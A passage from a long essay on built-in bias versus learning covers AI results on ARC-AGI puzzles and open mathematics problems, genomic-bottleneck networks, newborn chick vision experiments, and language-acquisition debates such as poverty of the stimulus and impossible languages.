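Other designers wrote the priors by hand. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short rules, guided by detectors they wrote for the kinds of pattern Chollet listed, and took 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combining it with the neural system that won in 2025 raised the score to 31.53 percent.

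The general approach starts from a language model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran several copies of an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, without internet access. Each copy wrote and tested small programs that might transform the grids. Another copy then inspected the solutions and revised the answers.

| System | Where its biases came from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
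|---|---|---|---|
| Case and Danger's program | detectors written by hand | – | 13.3% |
| Vakde's transformer | training on ARC puzzles alone | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | ARC-type puzzles, recursion, altered copies | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues' network | the same, with simpler recursion | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Frieder's agents | broad pretraining, then reinforcement learning | – | 87.2% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the gap between the last row and the others is far too large to be explained by the choice of puzzles. General models had also done well on the first version, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90 percent in December 2025.

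The best score on ARC-AGI-2 is higher still. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won this year's competition with 91.25 percent on hidden puzzles, up from 24.03 percent for last year's winner. Three other teams also passed 85 percent. The best small model that Faisal mentions, with 76 million weights and no pretraining on text, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard.

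### How much the designers still supplied for the puzzles

Small networks need built-in biases partly because they have so few examples. Glass and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 distinct Sudoku puzzles, each with 1,000 altered copies. Their network keeps a running average of its earlier outputs across steps, which adds no weights. Removing this averaging made the network fit the training puzzles better but cut the share of new puzzles it solved from 91.2 percent to 55 percent.

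More data can provide much of the same benefit. Another recursive network reached only about 20 percent after training on the 1,000 Sudokus, but a reported 97.5 percent after training on 3.8 million and using more recursion at test time.

The altered copies are useful only if the designer's knowledge is right. Glass and colleagues found an error in how TRM's designers had altered mazes. The task was to mark the shortest path, but many mazes have several, so a fixed rule selects one. Reflecting a maze together with its marked path often gives a path that the rule would not have selected. Training on these copies cut TRM's accuracy from 84.6 to 11.7 percent. When Glass and colleagues instead worked out the correct path for each altered maze, accuracy reached 94.5 percent.

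Designers put some of the help into the training tasks. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes VARC, a network that treats the puzzles as images. It learned from the official training puzzles and hundreds of thousands of extra examples generated by RE-ARC, a collection of programs, and then trained again on each test puzzle. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a 150-million-weight model trained on RE-ARC, four other public collections of ARC-style puzzles and a private one. The model cost about a fifty-seventh as much per puzzle as GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, at its lowest setting, or about an eleventh after OpenAI cut its prices. Designers who write thousands of similar puzzles are constructing an environment in Baxter's sense, and they need to know roughly what the test will contain.

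### New games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the Frostbite comparison. An agent sees a grid, can take a few kinds of action, and must discover both the rules and the goal. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored under 1 percent on it, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra, a general model, needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The model wrote out each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves.

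The result depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Faisal reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 and 100 percent in the same two setups, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard setup, 81.2 percent.

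*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar gain for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from keeping its reasoning and compressing long histories. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent by building a larger agent system around it.

So people did supply structure, but outside the network. Most of it was memory, like the stack and tape added to networks that had to handle long strings. Preserving a model's notes is a general mechanism that puts no knowledge of any particular game into the system, so it is very different from a bias designed for each problem.

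These results answer much of the doubt from 2016. People start a new game with years of experience of objects and other games. GPT-6 Astra had learned from an enormous amount of text, and it then learned new games from about as little play as people need. Lake and colleagues were still partly right about the kind of representation that would help. GPT-6 Astra wrote logical rules and Frieder's agents wrote programs, and both are made of reusable parts that describe how actions cause changes. The models learned to use such representations from human-written text and code, so nobody had to build them into the network.

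### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test, because no training set can contain the solution to an unsolved problem. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, posed in the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network of points and edges where removing a single edge never disconnects points that were connected, some collection of closed loops uses every edge exactly twice. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces use every edge twice, since each edge borders two faces. The same model had also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

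In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a fluid governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, roughly a century of work for a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

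The networks behind these results started with very little mathematics. A transformer's architecture builds in attention, weight sharing and position codes, and none of these refers to numbers, graphs or fluids. But the systems had at least three things that an untrained transformer lacks:

- Human text. Pretraining gave them textbooks, papers and worked proofs, the record of centuries of other people's search for useful concepts.
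- Reinforcement learning. After pretraining, developers rewarded the models for correct answers on large numbers of problems, which favours ways of reasoning that work on many of them.
- Proof checkers. In languages such as Lean, a program verifies every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The rules are built in and exact, as the rules of chess were for AlphaZero. They let agents discard wrong attempts without waiting for a human referee.

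It is hard to tell how much each contributed, because finding out would require training a comparable model on text without mathematics, at about the same cost as the original. Faisal reports that the organisers of the ARC competition saw 2026 as a year in which AI could work through open problems once people had formalised them. Writing a problem in a form that a checker can read is also human help, though it doesn't show how to solve the problem.

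### Which version of the 1992 claim survives

The strong claim fails in these cases. GPT-5.6 Sol settled a conjecture in graph theory without anyone building graph theory into it, and nobody designed separate biases for Pokémon and proofs. Baxter's theorem describes how a learner can acquire the important generalisations from other tasks, and models have done this through pretraining for language, puzzles and mathematics.

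An intermediate claim is more defensible than either the strong or the weak one. The examples of a hard task seldom contain enough information to determine its solution, so the learner must already have biases that suit the task. This is stronger than the weak claim, because a preference for smooth functions would not have been enough to solve ARC puzzles. Frieder's agents could infer each rule from a few pairs of grids only because of what their model had learned before.

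Choosing training data can be a kind of prewiring, as it is with data augmentation, Lake and Baroni's grammars and the RE-ARC programs. Ordinary text is different, because the people who collect it do not have to know which generalisations it contains. The network can learn the important generalisations from the text, whereas Geman and colleagues had asked designers to identify them.

Learning a bias this way requires many related tasks, which not every field has. In Baxter's worst-case analysis, the number of tasks needed grows with the size of the shared representation. Vakde's transformer was trained on only about 1,000 puzzles and no text, and it did worse on ARC-AGI-2 than Case and Danger's hand-written detectors.

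## How much structure animals and children start with

Newborn animals have no library of text or large set of practice tasks from which to learn biases, yet many learn quickly. Geman and colleagues attributed fast learning to suitable biases in the brain but left open how much of that bias is present at birth.

Nativists hold that important parts of the mind develop without depending on any particular experience, while empiricists hold that most of the mind's structure comes from experience, through learning mechanisms that work for many kinds of input. John Locke, an early empiricist, compared the newborn mind to white paper. Few people now defend the extreme version of either view, so the argument is mostly about how much is innate and how specific the innate parts are.

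### Marcus, LeCun and Manning

Gary Marcus, a nativist who disputed DeepMind's description of AlphaZero as a blank slate, points out that genes direct brain cells to divide, migrate and connect into a first draft of the brain. The basic structure of a newborn's brain forms even when its cells cannot exchange the signals through which experience mainly reaches the brain. Newborns can also tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, although the details that distinguish the two probably do not reach the womb.

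In a 2017 debate, Marcus listed ten things that an AI system might need from the start. They included ways of representing objects, places and causes, and the ability to recognise a thing wherever it appears. Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks, replied that none of the ten had to be innate.

Marcus (2022), in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, adds that nativists do not deny learning. Many of the innate things they propose are learning mechanisms. An animal that falls ill after eating something new will avoid that taste for a long time, and Marcus attributes this to an innate mechanism for learning one specific kind of fact. He suspects that people have many innate learning mechanisms, some general and others specific to one domain, perhaps language. He also argues that at least one learning mechanism must be innate, because otherwise each would have to be learned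 using another, without end. LeCun could accept this argument, because it supports only the weak claim.

LeCun explained his position in more detail in February 2018, in a discussion at Stanford with Christopher Manning, who studies language and computing. Abigail See (2018), who moderated, reports that both speakers thought some built-in structure was necessary. Manning called it a "necessary good" because the right structure lets a system learn more from less data. Phrases in language contain other phrases, so Manning thought networks for language should be built with the same nested structure, though he conceded that networks with built-in tree structures had given mixed results. He complained that huge datasets let researchers succeed with "glorified nearest neighbor learning", a comparison much like the one Geman and colleagues made in 1992.

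LeCun called structure a "necessary evil". He said that any built-in assumption is wrong for some of the data and may soon be obsolete. He noted that the brain has no weight sharing, yet it learns to detect edges much as a convolutional network does, because it is good at learning from unlabelled input. He also thought that a network without such built-in constraints would work equally well but take longer to train.

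Vision transformers have since matched convolutional networks when trained on enough images, and language models have become fluent without built-in syntax trees. Those results support LeCun. Manning's point was about learning from little data, where correct built-in structure still reduces the number of examples needed.

Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes a January newspaper interview in which LeCun recalled reading, as a student, a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget. LeCun decided that Chomsky's case for an inborn capacity for language could not be right, because "we learn everything". In another interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said he thinks prediction drives this learning, because a system that learns to predict what happens next has to discover the structure of what it watches.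 His example is gravity. Most six-month-olds don't yet expect an unsupported object to fall, but by ten months they do, and in between they drop toys from their highchairs and watch.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) that no natural organism starts from a randomly initialised network. They say animals inherit a highly specified nervous system, which constrains what they can learn and how fast. This nervous system also develops on a schedule. For example, babies at first see blurred images and move their muscles in groups, which simplifies early learning.

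### Counting the bits in a genome

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals owe most of their behavior to evolution rather than to learning. He begins with animals that have had little time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hunt without practice. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Pups raised by a mother of another species still dig the burrows of their own, so they cannot have learned the pattern from her.

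The instructions for such behaviour have to fit into the genome. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ units, each of which can be one of four chemical letters and so carries two bits. That makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections. To say where one connection leads, a list must pick one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. The whole list needs

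10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if the whole genome described only the brain. Zador rounds the gap up to six orders of magnitude. The genome has about one bit for every 17,000 connections.

The smallest brains have few enough neurons that a genome can hold a complete wiring diagram. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a full table of which neuron connects to which has 302 × 302 entries, or about 91,000 bits at one bit per entry. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits.

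Zador concludes that the human genome encodes rules for wiring the brain rather than specifying each connection. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size. Zador notes that the parts of the cortex that handle sight and sound have quite similar wiring, which suggests that evolution reused a general-purpose circuit with small changes.

The calculation puts an upper limit on how detailed innate knowledge can be, but it doesn't show how much of the genome's capacity evolution has used. Six billion bits could describe a great many specific biases, and the program that defines a transformer's architecture is tiny by comparison. The genome is therefore too small for every connection in the brain to be innate, but it could encode anything from a few general rules to Marcus's long list.

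Zador connects the argument with the bias/variance dilemma. A small genome restricts which brains are possible, and he suggests that this shifts the balance from variance towards bias. He repeats the textbook rule that larger networks need more data, which does not always hold for wide neural networks. His argument does not need this rule, since a newborn spider has no data on hunting whatever the size of its brain.

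He also proposes that training an artificial network resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning, because the network starts from nothing and has to acquire what an animal inherits. Pretraining fits this description, except that a pretrained model passes on all of its weights, whereas an animal passes on only what fits into its genome. Marcus objects to calling evolution a kind of learning, since nobody could disagree with the empiricists under such a broad definition. In the prewiring argument, evolution is a source of built-in bias whether or not it is called learning.

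### A small network that writes a large one

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador's group tested whether a short set of rules can produce a network that already knows how to do something. They used a small network, the "genome", to generate the weights of a large one, the "brain". Every unit in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. For each pair of units, the small network receives their two labels and outputs the weight of the connection between them.

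The training alternates between the two networks:

1. The large network trains on its task for a short time.
2. The small network learns to reproduce the resulting weights as well as it can.
3. The small network generates a fresh set of weights, and the large network starts again from these.

For handwritten digits, Shuvaev and colleagues repeated this cycle 500 times. They then tested the large network with the generated weights, before any further training.

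| Task | Weights and thresholds in the large network | Compression | Correct with generated weights | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10 percent right on either task. In the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million weights played almost as well on its first attempt as a fully trained one, even when its weights were compressed about 3,500-fold.

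The generated networks started with higher scores but did not learn faster. On CIFAR-10, their learning curves had the same shape as that of a network with random initial weights, but shifted earlier. These experiments therefore produced mainly innate ability rather than an innate talent for learning.

Transfer to new tasks depended on which part of the network Shuvaev and colleagues passed on. A genome trained on digits made the large network slightly slower at learning to recognise clothes, but one trained on CIFAR-10 helped with house numbers. When that genome generated all nine layers, training took about one pass through the data instead of 20. Copying the full set of weights worked equally well, but the genome was 92 times smaller. When the genome generated only the first layer, the network reached 50 percent accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when they copied that layer directly.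 Generating the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. Apparently, the early layers contained features that suit many pictures, while the last ones were specific to the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

Compression also discouraged odd solutions. A simulated cheetah that learned to run from random weights often ended up tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. A cheetah with a genome only 4.9 times smaller than its network ran normally from the first attempt. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by 50%, both versions did badly at first, but the compressed one recovered much sooner because it had no odd gait to unlearn.

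The compression falls far short of the 600,000-fold gap in people, and the genome learned from brains that had trained on the same task. Biological evolution cannot copy what an animal has learned back into its genes, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge. They expect the method to scale because labels grow slowly with the number of neurons. In a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, each label would need only 37 binary digits, so the small network would have 74 inputs instead of 20.

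*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that a recurrent network performed as well with generated weights as with directly trained ones, and that the generated weights were far more compressible. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome specifies a range for each weight instead of an exact value, and reports that this works better at high compression.

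Dupoux and colleagues propose letting simulated evolution choose a system's starting state, learning rules and order of experience, so that nobody has to design its biases by hand. People would supply only the environments and a measure of success. This would take a lot of computation, because a whole simulated lifetime counts as a single example for the evolutionary process, which would need millions of them.

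### Chicks that have seen one object

Animal experiments can test what a brain does with very little experience, if the experimenter controls everything the animal sees. Newborn chicks suit this well because they can walk on their first day and need no parent. In a study by Justin Wood, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone, each in its own chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a single three-dimensional shape on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds.

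In the second week, Wood showed the chicks the familiar object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other. Chicks imprint on what they see first, becoming attached to it and staying near it, so Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time by the familiar object. The chicks recognised it from all 12 ranges of viewpoints tested, 11 of which were new to them. They could not have done this just by comparing pixels, since a new view of the familiar object often differed more from what they had seen than the unfamiliar object did.

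Nativists think the chick's first week provides poor data and infer that the brain must supply the rest. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested this by training networks on simulated views of the same surroundings. They rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and recorded what a simulated chick saw as it wandered through them. For each of the four rearing conditions, they collected 80,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels at ten per second, or about 2.2 hours of experience. They trained vision transformers on these images for 100 passes, which would take about nine days to watch at that rate.

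The training used no labels. It pushed the network to represent images similarly if they appeared within 0.3 seconds of each other, and differently if they were further apart in time. The object rotates only about six degrees in 0.3 seconds, so the network learns to treat neighbouring views as the same thing and can link distant views through the ones between them.

Pandey and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its output, using labelled images of two objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. They then tested the classifier on the remaining range. All the transformers matched or beat the chicks, though the smallest did worse than the larger ones. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of training images.

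The comparison favours the networks because their classifier was trained on labelled pictures of both objects from nearly every side, whereas the chicks had seen one object from one side, without labels. The experiment therefore shows that the network's representation contains the information needed for recognition, but not that the network could have made the chick's choice without that extra training.

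*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to convolutional networks and several methods of learning without labels, starting with 10,000 images per condition. The networks again learned to recognise the object. Those that used time as a teaching signal also did well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks, which is better evidence of a similar process than matching average scores would be. The researchers infer that visual experience is much richer than nativists assume, because an animal that moves its head collects thousands of varied views of even one object.

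This counts against the strong claim for object recognition, since a vision transformer starts with no knowledge of objects or even a preference for nearby pixels. But some bias is still built in through the training rule the researchers chose, which assumes that things seen in quick succession belong together. That is true almost everywhere in the physical world, so evolution could have built the assumption into many animals without tailoring it to any object. The chicks also started with a drive to stay near the first thing they saw, which the networks did not need.

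Chicks' innate abilities seem to depend on the right kind of input. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments in which chicks grew up with either a normal virtual object or a line drawing. Chicks raised with the normal object learned to recognise objects, but those raised with the line drawing did not. Adult humans find line drawings easy, so a general innate ability to read outlines cannot explain the other chicks' success.

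Some empiricists appeal to experience before birth. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) trained transformers on simulated prenatal experience and found that they developed a large-scale organisation like that of newborn visual systems. It concludes that genes need not play a central role in this organisation. But showing that prenatal experience would be enough to produce the organisation does not show that it does so in animals. Brains can form without any signals between their cells, which is evidence that genes can lay out the basic structure by themselves, though not necessarily its finer organisation.

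### Video from an infant's head

Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained general-purpose network architectures without labels on about 200 hours of video from a camera worn by one child over roughly two years. They then tested the learned representations on standard tasks, such as sorting photographs into categories. The best networks averaged about 70 percent of the score of a strong network trained on ImageNet. Recordings from two other children gave similar results.

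In 2024 Lake, Wai Keen Vong and others studied word learning from the same kind of data. They used 61 hours of video from a single child between 6 and 25 months old, about 1 percent of the child's waking time, along with transcripts of what people said nearby. One network processed the pictures and another processed the words. Training made the representations of a picture and an utterance more similar if they occurred together, and less similar if they did not.

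The test was modeled on experiments with children. Given a word such as "ball", the system had to choose the matching picture from four. It was right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, a large model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, scored about 67 percent. The system could also pick out some objects in photographs unlike any in the child's home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* reports that the system did worse on things that vary a lot in appearance, such as toys.

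Empiricists infer that a child's experience contains enough information to learn what many nouns refer to, without innate rules such as "a new word probably names a whole object". Nativists reply that the child's attention has already shaped the recordings, because a head-mounted camera points wherever the child turns and adults tend to talk about what a child is attending to. If children have innate preferences about where to look, the network benefits from those preferences without having them built in. Nouns are also the easiest case, since most grammar has no visible counterpart.

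### Questions that children seldom hear

Nativists argue that children end up with grammatical rules that the sentences they hear do not determine, so something innate must select the right ones. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and Mitchell's argument for inductive bias has the same form.

English yes/no questions are the classic case. A child hears "The dog is barking" and "Is the dog barking?". Two rules would produce the question:

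- Move the first "is" to the front.
- Move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

A child could learn to turn a statement into a question by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" of the main clause. For "The dog that is hungry is barking", the first rule produces "Is the dog that hungry is barking?", which no English speaker says, and the second produces the correct "Is the dog that is hungry barking?" The second rule is hierarchical, meaning that it depends on how words group into phrases, while the first depends only on their order. Chomsky argued that children settle on the hierarchical rule although they rarely or never hear the questions that would decide between the two, so they must expect grammatical rules to be hierarchical.

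Empiricists can answer that other sentences provide indirect evidence. The words "the dog that is hungry" can be replaced as a group by "it" and appear together in many positions. A learner that has to explain all the sentences it hears, not just questions, benefits from representing phrases. Once it does, the hierarchical rule for questions is the simpler one.

In 2018 Tom McCoy and colleagues tested this by training recurrent networks to turn statements into questions. The artificial training examples fitted both a rule based on word order and a hierarchical rule, and the networks learned the one based on word order. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* reports that in 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on the same dataset to predict every word of every sentence, as language models do, and that these networks learned the hierarchical rule. The data contained enough indirect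 evidence for the hierarchical rule, but a learner could use it only if its objective covered the rest of the language.

A 2023 test with real speech gave a less favourable result. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers to predict the next word in transcripts of adults talking to children. The networks predicted well, but on questions their behaviour fit the wrong rule better than the right one. Yedetore and colleagues concluded that generalising as children do, but from text alone, requires stronger biases than standard networks have. The bias could still be a general one, or it could come from information that transcripts leave out, such as tone of voice and what the speakers are doing.

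### What a language model can and cannot show

If a language model learns a grammatical construction, then a learner with the model's biases can learn that construction from the model's training data. Such results can counter arguments that learning is impossible without a particular kind of example. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman recommend testing these arguments by removing the supposedly necessary examples from the training text and checking whether the model still learns the construction.

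In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied the odd English pattern in "a beautiful five days", where "a" goes with a plural. They removed every sentence containing it from a collection of about 100 million words and trained transformers on the rest. The models still gave the pattern a higher probability than scrambled versions of it. They learned it less well when the researchers also removed related phrases such as "a few days", which suggests that they had been generalising from these phrases. Learning a rare construction may therefore require neither examples of it nor an innate rule.

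The same result does not show that children learn the pattern this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a child hears an estimated 2 to 7 million words a year, while recent large models train on tens of trillions of word pieces. At 7 million words a year, a child would take about 1.4 million years to hear ten trillion words. The extra data could make up for a bias that children have and the model lacks.

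Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has limited entrants to 10 million or 100 million words, removing most of the extra data that language models usually get compared with children. In the first round, the best entries did better on the contest's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on simple text before harder text, which mostly did not help. These results show that a child-sized amount of data is enough to learn a good deal of grammar, given a suitable architecture and training method. But people found those architectures by comparing many candidates, so the designers' choices may have supplied part of what evolution supplies to a child.

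Another objection applies even when the amount of data is the same. The architecture might contain a hidden preference for language, since engineers developed attention for translating and processing text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2020 study by McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen, which found that several common kinds of network had no preference for hierarchical rules. That counts against the objection for those networks, but the result with Ahuja's training objective shows that a preference for hierarchical rules can appear when the same data are used differently.

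The other objection is that a model may not have learned the same rules as people. Linguists distinguish competence, the rules a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker says. The argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about competence. If a model produces perfect questions using some other system that compresses text well, its success would not explain how children come to know the rules they do. Researchers have therefore looked inside models and found representations of grammatical properties such as number. Changing those representations changes the model's output. This is evidence that models use some of the structures linguists describe, but not that they have the same grammar as people.

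### Languages that nobody speaks

Some linguists think the power of language models makes them poor evidence about how people learn language. Andrea Moro and colleagues argued in 2023 that human languages obey limits. For instance, no known language forms a question by reversing the order of all the words. If a model learns such an "impossible" language as easily as English, it lacks the constraints that define human language, and we can learn little about people from its success with English.

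Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on each such variant of English and found every variant harder for the models than English itself. Some variants reversed each sentence or moved all the even-numbered words to the front. Others required counting, such as placing a verb's ending four words after the verb. Critics replied that only two of the variants were clearly harder. Futrell and Mahowald, who took part in the experiment, reject this reading and note that they had attributed the difference in difficulty to inductive biases that suit language.

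People may be able to learn a wider range of languages than the prewiring argument assumes. In a 2003 experiment, adult volunteers learned an artificial version of Italian, with rules thought to be impossible in human languages, about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. But they may have been solving a puzzle instead of acquiring a language, so the result doesn't show what children would do.

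To be evidence against nativism, the view that language requires innate linguistic knowledge, a model must have no bias specific to language. But to resemble people, it must also prefer human languages to impossible ones. A model can meet both requirements if its preference comes from a more general bias. One candidate is a bias towards local patterns, in which words that help to predict each other are close together. Human languages tend to have this property. Reversing a sentence preserves it, while shuffling words or counting across them disrupts it. The same bias is also useful for music and for events in time.

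In their 2026 reply to 25 commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald say that language models change what the answer to the learning problem could look like, but do not remove the problem and are not evidence against innate biases. Linguists had often pictured the bias as a hard limit, with the child choosing from a fixed set of possible grammars by setting a few switches. In large networks, soft preferences within a very large space of possible functions matter most. Some of these preferences may be specific to language, while others serve many tasks. Critics objected that every learner has hard limits, since none can learn a function that no computer can calculate. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but answer that such limits explain very little about which grammar a learner picks.

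Their view is compatible with Marcus's guess that people have a mixture of specific and general mechanisms, and it leaves the proportions open. Dupoux and colleagues suggest narrowing this down by comparing how many hours of exposure a machine and a child need to reach the same command of a language. The network trained on 61 hours of recordings from one child's life learned to match some nouns to pictures, whereas children can hold conversations by the age of four or five.
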